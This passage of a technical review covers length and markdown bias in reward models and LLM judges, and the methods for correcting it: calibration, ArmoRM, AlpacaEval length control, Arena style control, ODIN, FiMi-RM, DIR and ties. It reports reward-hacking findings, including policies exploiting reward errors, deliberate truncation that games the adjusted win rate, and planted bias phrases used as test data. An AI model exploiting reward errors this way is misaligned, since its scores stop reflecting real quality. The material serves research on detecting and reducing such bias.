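| Gemma, FsfairX | 62.8% → 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.2% → 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 |

The gains are large, but they are measured by length-controlled win rate, which relies on the assumption being tested. This metric uses a regression to remove the part of a judge's preference associated with length. If the extra length in the original policies' responses added useful content, both the reward and the evaluation would discount it.

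Eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and school maths, provide a more independent check. DPO on the original scores lowered the average result, for example from 63.7 to 55.3 for Gemma with FsfairX. Both the curve and the fixed penalty reduced this drop, which is good evidence that the original rewards did some harm, but not that the curve is the right remedy. The fixed penalty also achieved much of the gain in win rate, reaching 48.4% for Llama with GRM and 67.5% for Gemma with FsfairX.

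### Markdown

The same method works for any countable feature. Huang and colleagues counted headings, list items and bold strings in each answer and fitted the curve to that count. Average RewardBench accuracy rose by 1.8 points with the local average and 1.9 with locally weighted regression.

Fitting length and markdown together raised accuracy by 2.6 points, less than the 2.9 from length alone. If each correction had removed a separate bias, the two together should have done better than either. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the features are correlated and because their method gives both equal weight when choosing neighbouring answers. Given the correlation, part of the 1.9-point gain from markdown alone may have come from length. And since shorter answers tend to win on RewardBench, adding markdown to the fit may have made the correction favour them less.

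### ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built residualising into a reward model from the start. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts ratings on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network reads the prompt and gives each objective a weight, and the final score is the weighted sum. The weights can't be negative, so if most objectives rise with verbosity, no choice of weights can cancel the bias. They therefore adjust each objective first:

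rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢv,

where v is the predicted verbosity rating and λᵢ is the value that makes rᵢ′ uncorrelated with v on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With the ordinary correlation, this condition gives λᵢ = cov(rᵢ, v)/var(v), which is the slope from regressing the objective on verbosity. ArmoRM uses the rank correlation instead, but the idea is the same.

If gᵢ(x) is the weight of objective i for prompt x, the total penalty per unit of verbosity is Σ gᵢ(x)λᵢ. Suppose λ is 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for correctness. The penalty is then 0.55 for a prompt where the two have equal weight and 0.3 for one where correctness has all the weight. The penalty therefore varies with the prompt, unlike a fixed penalty or a single curve. But it depends on which objectives matter for the prompt, and it reflects how long the answer should be only to the extent that the weights, which the network learns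 from preference data, happen to capture that.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model whose network it uses. Scores changed in nearly all the categories, and hard chat rose from 65.1 to 76.8. Wang and colleagues did not test the model without the verbosity adjustment, so the gain could come from the 19 objectives, the prompt-dependent weights or the adjustment. The target of zero correlation also relies on the same assumption as the curve, which in this case has to hold on UltraFeedback.

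### Re-tests by other researchers

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses the curve and the fixed penalty as baselines for its own method. It tests FsfairX and a smaller version of GRM on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench is the fairer test because it balances style between right and wrong answers, so a reward model can't gain just by preferring the plainer style.

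| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, curve | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

For GRM the curve worked almost as intended, bringing easy and hard accuracy within three points of each other. For FsfairX it replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Easy accuracy had been 39 points above hard accuracy and ended 20 points below it. If the correction had removed the style effect exactly, all three accuracies would presumably have been near the 75% that FsfairX achieves when the styles match, but the overcorrection cancelled the gain.

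On RewardBench, where shorter answers tend to be right, the same correction raised FsfairX's accuracy by 3.4 points, from 86.7% to 90.1%. It brought no gain on RM-Bench, where style is balanced. GRM showed the opposite pattern, gaining about a point on RM-Bench and losing a quarter of a point on RewardBench. Still, the difference for FsfairX is a reason to discount the original RewardBench results.

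Shinoda and colleagues also repeated the DPO experiment. The preferred answer was the longer one in 63% of pairs with FsfairX's original scores and in 42% with the corrected scores. Both answers in a pair came from the same model and answered the same prompt, so a correction that only removed the reward's dependence on length would probably have left this share closer to half. The share likely fell below half because the pooled curve was steeper than the relation between length and reward within prompts. With GRM, the share fell only from 55% to 53%.

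The length-controlled win rate rose in all four pairings, by between 1 and 5 points. The ordinary win rate fell in three of the four, by as much as 7 points, and so did the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10. Both evaluations used language models as judges, which may favour long answers, so a fall in the ordinary win rate doesn't prove that the answers got worse. Neither measure is enough to establish whether the answers improved. The fixed penalty beat the curve on length-controlled win rate in every pairing, whereas the curve had done better in the original experiments.

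The method did worse on maths. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reward models that score each step of a solution. When these models chose among 16 solutions, accuracy on one test fell from 44.8% to 40.4% with the local average and to 39.0% with the regression. A fixed penalty left it at 44.8%. Both re-tests come from researchers with a rival method, who had little reason to tune the curve, but the original experiments didn't tune it for each reward model either.

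### Using correctness instead of assuming equal quality

When answers can be checked, a developer can replace the assumption with data. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on maths problems using scores from a critic, a network that predicts whether a solution will turn out correct. Longer solutions tended to score lower, which was partly justified because they were more often wrong. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was still −0.43.

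Li and colleagues sorted 512 solutions into ten groups by length and estimated how the score changed from group to group among solutions with the same outcome, correct or incorrect. A hypothetical example shows why the outcome must be held fixed. Suppose correct solutions score 0.9 if short and 0.8 if long, and incorrect ones score 0.3 if short and 0.2 if long, so the bias against long solutions is 0.1. If 80% of short solutions are correct but only 40% of long ones are, the average scores are 0.78 and 0.44. Fitting score to length alone would count the whole gap of 0.34 as bias, and the correction would give long solutions 0.24 points too much. Comparing solutions with the same outcome gives the correct bias of 0.1.

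Even this estimate was not exact enough to use as a continuous reward, because the policy could exploit any remaining dependence on length by writing longer or shorter solutions. Li and colleagues therefore converted the corrected score to pass or fail, so a solution already above the threshold gained nothing from a further change in length. The correction needed only 512 labelled solutions, although training the critic had taken about 560,000. Open-ended requests, such as requests for advice, have no comparable labels.

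## Leaderboards that adjust for length and style

Public leaderboards also lack an answer key for open-ended requests, but they record which model wrote each answer. A regression can use each model's general strength as a rough control for quality while estimating the effect of length. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena have both done this since 2024.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average is the model's win rate. Because the judge favours long answers, a model can raise its win rate by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length.

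They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

P(m beats b) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x].

The first term is the difference in general strength. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. In the third term, γ_x measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once, using all models, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change old scores.

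The correction sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over the instructions:

adjusted win rate = 100 · average of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x].

Suppose the strength term is −0.5, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the model wins 57% of comparisons. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to 38%.

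Dubois and colleagues base their estimate on the idea of a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of replacing the baseline with the model while holding the length difference at zero. Length is a mediator because the choice of model affects length, and length affects the judge. The controlled direct effect excludes anything a model gains by writing more, even when the extra content is useful. Interpreting the estimate this way also requires assuming that the regression includes everything that affects both length and the judge's preference.

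The length adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over the 38 models on both leaderboards, though a bootstrap test gives p = 0.07, so the gain could be due to chance. Because the Arena didn't yet adjust for length, the closer agreement suggests that the judge had favoured length more than people did. An early GPT-4 model with short answers rose 20 places. The models that fell most were open ones trained with RLHF, including one that used best-of-16 selection.

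After adjustment, asking for more or less detail also changed the scores less, though not for every model. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate originally ranged from 23% when it was asked for concise answers to 64% when it was asked for detail. The adjusted range was 42% to 52%. The range for Mixtral, an open model, shrank from 11 points to less than one, but the range for GPT-3.5 grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2.

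### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows a user two anonymous answers and asks which is better. Its ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model with one strength β for each language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that started the Arena, adds style features z to that regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

The features compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. Each is a relative difference, which for length is

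(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

followed by a normalisation. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33. The fitted coefficients were:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Markdown only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

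If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models. The coefficient on lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was due to a preference for longer answers. This supports the earlier suspicion that correcting for markdown alone also partly corrects for length.

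The table shows how the August 2024 ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially.

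The Arena uses the same style coefficients for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each. The Arena therefore still corrects the score of a model that always writes long answers, based on how voters treat length in other models' answers. That correction will be wrong if the model's extra words are more useful, or less useful, than most.

LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. A worked chain of reasoning, for example, makes an answer both longer and better, and the regression would count some of that benefit as style. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials to measure the effects of length and markdown.

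### How leaderboards use the method in 2026

Arena, now a company, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and its code, image and video leaderboards in one version only. *Arena-Rank*, released under the company's earlier name, LMArena, is the open-source code behind the rankings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the style features to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds.

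In August 2025 the company made the standard Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records two corrections added in May 2026, when votes from battles inside direct chats began to count. One is for voters' preference for the answer on the left in these battles, and the other is for an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, markdown and loading time.

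Screen position and loading time are easier cases than length, because neither is part of the answer. Removing their effects can't remove useful content.

### Models that are always longer than the baseline

AlpacaEval's adjusted win rate estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long, which may never happen in the data. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the method needs both long and short answers from each model (the overlap condition), and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them.

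Suppose, for example, that a model's answers are all so much longer than the baseline's that tanh(ΔL/s) is always close to 1. The data then determine only the sum θ + φ (taking the baseline's strength as zero and ignoring the instruction term). If the sum is 0.8, a strength of 0.8 with no length effect fits as well as a strength of 0.3 with a length effect of 0.5. The adjusted win rate is 69% in the first case and 57% in the second.

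D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this problem in one of their own results. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, which lengthened its answers by 1,883 characters on average. Its adjusted win rate rose by 7.0 points, but its best gain on MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, was 2.5 points. Another training method raised the adjusted win rate by less, 5.1 points, but the MixEval-Hard score by more, 7.7 points.

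They didn't test whether length caused the mismatch. On a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, the first model's best gain was 5.1 points. A lack of overlap also doesn't always raise a model's score. In another of their runs, answers grew by 12,669 characters and the adjusted win rate fell by 22 points. They suggest asking each model for shorter or longer answers to supply the comparisons missing from the data.

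### Gaming the adjusted score

A developer can exploit the length term deliberately. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because every short answer was now bad, the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

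Their remedy is a mild penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's strength before length. It reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models. When the data can't separate strength from length, the penalty also favours the explanation with the smaller length effect, so a model that always writes at length may keep much of its length bonus.

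They also tried averaging the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones, weighting the two equally. This method needs enough answers in both groups, and truncating answers raised its score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points for the regression with the penalty.

Changing the requested length is a less artificial way to move the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, and the model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the limits varied. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions at five lengths. Its adjusted win rate rose from 44% at about 150 words to 54% at about 700, then fell to 36% at about 900.

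Not all of these shifts show a failure to remove length bias, because a model that has to answer in fewer words may leave out something useful, and a good measure should register that. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the underlying problem is ambiguous requests. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages. Its alternative benchmark adds a word limit to each prompt, and an answer over the limit loses automatically. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in nearly half of its answers. Stating a limit makes length part of the task, so nobody has to estimate a length effect, but the benchmark tests only requests with a stated maximum.

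### AdapAlpaca and human judgements

Hu and colleagues compared the adjusted win rate with the choices of 25 people who worked with language models in industry or research. Five of them judged each pair of answers. Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, which replaces the fixed baseline with GPT-4 answers in the same 200-word length band as the answer under test. The table shows win rates in per cent. "Enhanced" answers come from the prompt for detail, relevance and logic described earlier.

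| Answers tested | People, usual baseline | Judge, unadjusted | Judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 |

For concise GPT-4 answers, the length-controlled figure is 24 points above the human figure, while the unadjusted figure is 5 points above it. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable, because length strongly affects what people prefer.

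However, the 24-point gap overstates the error, because the people compared short answers with long ones, while the adjusted win rate estimates the result at equal length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants the equal-length comparison. The last column is a closer match, and the gap for concise GPT-4 answers measured against it is about 6 points.

But the gap remains 18 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen, whose concise answers people disliked even when compared with short GPT-4 answers. Poor overlap in length may explain this. The usual baseline averages 364 words, and a concise answer would rarely be that long, so the regression would be extrapolating from very few comparisons.

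With AdapAlpaca, the judge's win rates were within about 1.2 points of those from human judges for all three models. This is good evidence for comparing answers of similar length when possible. But this method requires a set of reference answers at each length, and writing to a word limit may itself make an answer better or worse.

AdapAlpaca also gives a rough idea of how much length contributes to gains from preference training. DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models by 4.7 to 8.3 points against the usual baseline, but by only 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of similar length. Matching for length therefore removed between a sixth and a third of each gain.

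### What transfers to a training reward

Dubois and colleagues suggest using their correction in RLHF, but leave this to future work. The first difficulty is that the strength term, β or θ, can control for general quality only when the answers come from different models, as on a leaderboard. A reward model in training usually scores several answers from one policy, so the term is the same for every answer and cancels. The remaining slope then again mixes a bonus for length with the better content of longer answers.

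Hu and colleagues found that ten reward models gave GPT-4's concise answers an average score of 1.2, its ordinary answers 3.2 and its detailed answers 4.1. People ranked the three styles in the same order, so a correction that made the reward models score all three equally would have moved them away from human preferences.

A leaderboard also needs to be correct only on average. Suppose the longer of two answers always scores 0.4 points higher. On half the prompts the extra words are padding, and on the other half they make the answer 0.4 points better. Subtracting 0.2 points from the longer answer on every prompt gives the correct average advantage of 0.2. If these adjusted scores were used as a reward, they would still favour padding by 0.2 points on the first half and undervalue the better answer by 0.2 on the second. Best-of-N selection would keep choosing the padded answers on the first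 half.

The Arena's length feature is also hard to convert into a correction for a single answer, because it depends on both answers in a pair. For answers of similar length, it is close to half the difference in their log lengths, so the nearest equivalent is a fixed penalty per doubling of length rather than per token. No set of individual penalties reproduces it exactly. The feature is 0.33 between answers of 100 and 200 tokens, and also between 200 and 400, but it is 0.60 between 100 and 400, whereas individual penalties would add up to 0.67.

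Developers optimise models for leaderboards. The Arena's operators said that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick on their site was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Training against a reward optimises a model far more directly, because every update depends on the scores of individual answers. The policy can therefore learn to exploit errors in those scores that a leaderboard would average out.

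## Removing the feature while the reward model is trained

Subtracting a length effect from finished scores leaves the reward model unchanged. A developer who trains the reward model can instead add a penalty to the training loss, or change the training pairs, so that the model doesn't learn the length bonus. This is meant to make the model learn to use other evidence of quality in the text, which subtraction can't do. Each of these methods makes either the score, the network's internal representation or the training labels independent of length.

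### Two heads, one of them discarded

An early design comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*. They put two linear layers, or heads, on the same network. One gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The training loss has three parts:

1. The usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum r_Q + r_L, so that the heads together predict people's choices.
2. A length term, |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L), where L is length in tokens and ρ is the correlation over a training batch. It is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score rises exactly in line with it.
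3. A term that keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles.

Reinforcement learning then uses r_Q alone.

This is very close to residualising. In the invented example with r = q + 0.5L, the only split that fully satisfies the length term gives 0.9L to the length head and q − 0.4L to the quality head. The quality head's output is then the residual from regressing the score on length alone.

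Chen and colleagues trained the model from Vicuna-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy was 82% when people had preferred the longer answer and 45% when they had preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the quality score was higher for the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, still more often than people preferred it, despite the near-zero correlation. The ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs.

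The likely reason is that a batch contains answers to different prompts, and the penalty applies to the correlation across all of them. Adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt doesn't change the preference loss, so the network can use such constants to satisfy the penalty. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 0 and 1. The correlation over all four is zero, yet the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. Penalising the correlation between score differences and length differences within pairs would prevent the network from satisfying the penalty this way.

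### Fitting a curve and penalising it

The correlation in ODIN measures only a straight-line relation. FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, replaces the line with a learned curve. Training has three stages:

1. For 480 steps, the reward model learns from preferences in the ordinary way and picks up a length bias.
2. For 240 steps, a small network of about 6,400 parameters learns to predict the score from length alone. Its objective is the highest possible correlation between prediction and score.
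3. For 218 steps, the two networks take turns, as described earlier. The correlation penalty now enters the reward model's loss, and the small network refits the curve to the changed scores.

The fitted curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it flattens, and in some cases it falls slightly.

Among all functions of length, the average score at each length, E[r | L], has the highest correlation with the score. The second stage therefore learns, up to scale, the same kind of curve that post-hoc calibration estimates. The square of its correlation with the score is

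var(E[r | L]) / var(r),

which is the share of the score's variance that length can predict. Pushing this to zero is the same goal as subtracting the curve. The penalty uses correlations over a batch, as ODIN's does, which leaves the loophole with prompts open.

FiMi-RM uses a penalty to change the reward model's weights, whereas residualising subtracts a fitted effect from the model's scores. The preference loss rises if the penalty removes something that helps predict people's choices, and in the third stage the Bradley-Terry loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566. Training balances this loss against the penalty, so it does not guarantee that the fitted effect is removed completely. Using a penalty might avoid some of the harm that subtracting a fitted curve did to maths reward models in *CoLD*, but the FiMi-RM experiments do not include models that score maths step by step.

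The curve adds fairly little over a straight line. In best-of-8 selection with Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 72.6% with the curve, 71.7% with a straight line, and 68.3% with the ordinary reward model (the ablation table lists 69.3%). A polynomial did worse than no correction, at 67.1%.

The best evidence for FiMi-RM is the ordinary win rate, which is not adjusted to favor shorter answers. When the reward model relabelled preference pairs for DPO, mean answer length fell from 1,089 characters to 757 and the ordinary win rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. GPT-4 was the judge, and any bias it had toward long answers would have reduced this gain. With Gemma2-9B, the win rate rose less, from 59.8% to 61.6%.

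### Penalising the difference in representations

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, apply the penalty inside the network. For each training pair, their method, DIR, takes the network's last hidden state for the chosen answer and subtracts the one for the rejected answer. Call the difference Δh. A small classifier q tries to tell from Δh which answer is longer, and b records the truth. The classifier trains to get better at this, and the reward model trains to make it fail. The penalty for pair i is

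log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average over j of log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ),

where j runs over all the pairs in the batch. It is large when the classifier is more confident in the true label than in labels taken from other pairs. With a good enough classifier, the average penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between Δh and b, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent. Unlike a correlation, it also registers relations that aren't straight lines. The total loss is the preference loss plus λ times the penalty.

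The margin by which the chosen answer wins depends only on Δh. If Δh contained no information about b, the margin would have the same distribution whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter, and accuracy would be equal in the two groups. This requirement on Δh resembles Veitch and colleagues' condition of independence among texts with the same label. It also compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt can't satisfy it. But it is very hard to meet, because any content that fits only in a long answer also shows which answer is longer.

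At the recommended setting, λ = 1, the network is still a long way from independence. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. That is a pooled figure, so it may understate what changed within prompts. A larger weight has a much stronger effect on accuracy:

| RM-Bench accuracy | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer has the plainer style (hard) | 47.9% | 64.4% |
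| Same style (normal) | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Right answer has the more elaborate style (easy) | 88.9% | 74.9% |
| Average | 69.4% | 70.2% |

The average rises slightly, mostly because the gain on plain answers is a little larger than the loss on elaborate ones. Normal accuracy, which a preference for style can't raise or lower, falls by 2.3 points. On RewardBench, accuracy was highest at λ = 1 and much lower at λ = 10, which Li and colleagues describe as overcorrection.

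They also tested DIR on biases they had added themselves, so the right result was known. They took about 71,600 ordinary preference pairs and added some that compared an answer with a copy of itself in bold, always labelling the bold copy as better. They did something similar with lists. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data and the list pairs 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. With DIR the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in three categories and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth. The penalty can clearly remove a bonus for a feature that has nothing to do with quality, but length is rarely unrelated to quality.

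Penalties on two features can weaken each other. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" in 40% of the training answers, usually the preferred ones. They then tested the models on pairs in which only the worse answer contained the phrase. Accuracy was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model, 88.6% with a penalty on the phrase alone, and 84.4% with penalties on both the phrase and length. The length correlation was 0.481 with no penalty, 0.424 with a penalty on length alone, and 0.445 with both.

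### Adding length back for some prompts

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that removing length equally from every prompt lowers accuracy. Their method, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, and a third head that reads only the prompt. The final score is

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + p(x) · r_L(x, y),

where p(x) sets how much length counts for prompt x. It might be 0.8 for "Explain to me like I'm five" and 0.1 for a question about what makes garlic spicy. This is close to the ideal reached earlier, in which the value of length depends on what the user needs.

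However, p(x) is learned from the same preference data as the rest of the reward model. If people prefer padded answers for some kinds of prompt, the prompt head will learn to reward padding on those prompts. ALBM can separate prompts where people rewarded length from prompts where they didn't, but it can't determine whether length deserved the reward.

On WebGPT, ALBM raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.2%, while a version of ODIN lowered it to 57.9%. Bu and colleagues tried four other settings, two with different test data and two with different base models. ALBM beat ODIN in all four but beat the ordinary reward model in only one. On Stack, for example, ALBM lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 59.1%. The researchers also note that length bias doesn't appear with every model and dataset, so a developer should check for it before correcting it.

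### Balancing the data

Some methods change the training pairs instead of the loss. The simplest drops pairs until the longer answer wins half the time at every length difference. Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023, and Bu and colleagues used it as a baseline, with bins 10 tokens wide.

Balancing amounts to a hidden subtraction. Let ΔL be the length difference in a pair, taken as longer minus shorter, and Δq the difference in quality. Suppose people choose the longer answer with log-odds Δq + bΔL. Dropping pairs according to which answer won shifts the log-odds by an amount that depends only on the shares kept, a standard property of logistic models. On the balanced data they become

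Δq + bΔL − log[w(ΔL) / (1 − w(ΔL))],

where w(ΔL) is the share of pairs that the longer answer won before balancing. If that share was 60%, the reward model learns to take log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, off the longer answer's lead. It takes off the same amount if b is zero and the longer answers won purely on merit. Balancing therefore relies on the same assumption as post-hoc calibration, that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average.

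### Writing new pairs

A developer can avoid that assumption by editing answers so that length and content vary separately. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in two ways, changing the length while keeping the content, or making the content worse while keeping the length. The rest of the method works as follows:

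1. An existing reward model scores each original pair and several versions in which one answer has a new length.
2. If the preference flips in more than half of these versions, the pair counts as length-biased. This happened for 47% of the pairs.
3. For each biased pair, a reward model trains on the versions that flipped, with the flipped preference as the label. It also trains to prefer original answers to degraded ones of the same length.

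Both answers in a training pair have about the same length, so these pairs make length useless as a clue without teaching the model that shorter is better. A weakness is that the flipped labels come from a reward model, not from people. A flip could also mean that shortening an answer removed something useful.

The reward model lost its preference for length. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. But guessing would score 50%, and average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to that, at 48.6% before and 50.6% after. In RewardBench's chat category, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. There is little sign that the model learned to judge content instead. A policy trained on the corrected reward still raised the ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6% while roughly halving answer length. A reward model this close to chance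 seems unlikely to have guided the policy to better content, so the gain may have come mainly from brevity.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe what a given reward model seems to reward, instead of choosing the features in advance. They checked each description by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one reward model they found six suspicious features, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details. They then added such features to rejected answers and fine-tuned three reward models to keep preferring the original chosen answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

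| Reward model | RewardHackBench, before | After more ordinary data | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

RewardHackBench tests resistance to such tricks. The control in the middle column, trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data, achieved 60% to 70% of the gain. On JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, the targeted pairs made a larger difference for the first two models. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with the targeted pairs and to 65.1% with the control data. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, changed by less than two points in either direction.

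One of the six habits that He and colleagues treat as biases is adding a stated level of confidence to a prediction. But when the confidence is accurate, stating it is part of the answer's quality. Training against this habit could make reward models even less tolerant of hedged answers.

### Ties

As noted earlier, pairs that put a feature only in the losing answer can turn a bonus into a penalty. If m is the extra score that the feature earns, the loss on such a pair is log(1 + exp(m)), which keeps falling as m becomes negative. A tie avoids this. It pairs two equally good answers that differ in the feature, and either one is equally likely to carry the label "better". The average loss is then

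−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. The push towards zero has size ½ tanh(m/2). That is 0.45 at m = 3 and 0.23 at m = 1, and it disappears once the model is indifferent.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses ties for policies trained with DPO, but the argument also applies to a reward model that is linear in its features. In this analysis, a spurious feature gains weight either because it differs on average between winners and losers, or because it correlates with differences in real quality and so inherits some of their predictive power. More data of the same kind doesn't remove either effect. Ties counteract both, because the two responses in a tie are equal in quality and neither is the winner.

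A tie has no effect when the model already gives both responses the same score, so some ties are more useful than others. Moya and colleagues prove that, for small changes to the training data, the best set consists of the ties with the greatest predicted effect on the spurious weights. Computing that effect takes a lot of computation. Under an extra assumption about how ties are distributed, choosing the ties with the largest score gap |m| is a good substitute and requires only the scores. In their experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

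Tie labels still depend on someone knowing that the two answers are equally good. If lengthening an answer also makes it more useful, labelling the pair a tie teaches the reward model to ignore the improvement.

### Accuracy when the longer answer is better

A method that only makes a reward model favour shorter answers will gain accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right and lose accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right. The table shows results for methods that have separate figures for these two groups. All three datasets use human preference labels, and each arrow points from the ordinary reward model's result to the corrected model's.

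| Method and test data | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Length correlation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
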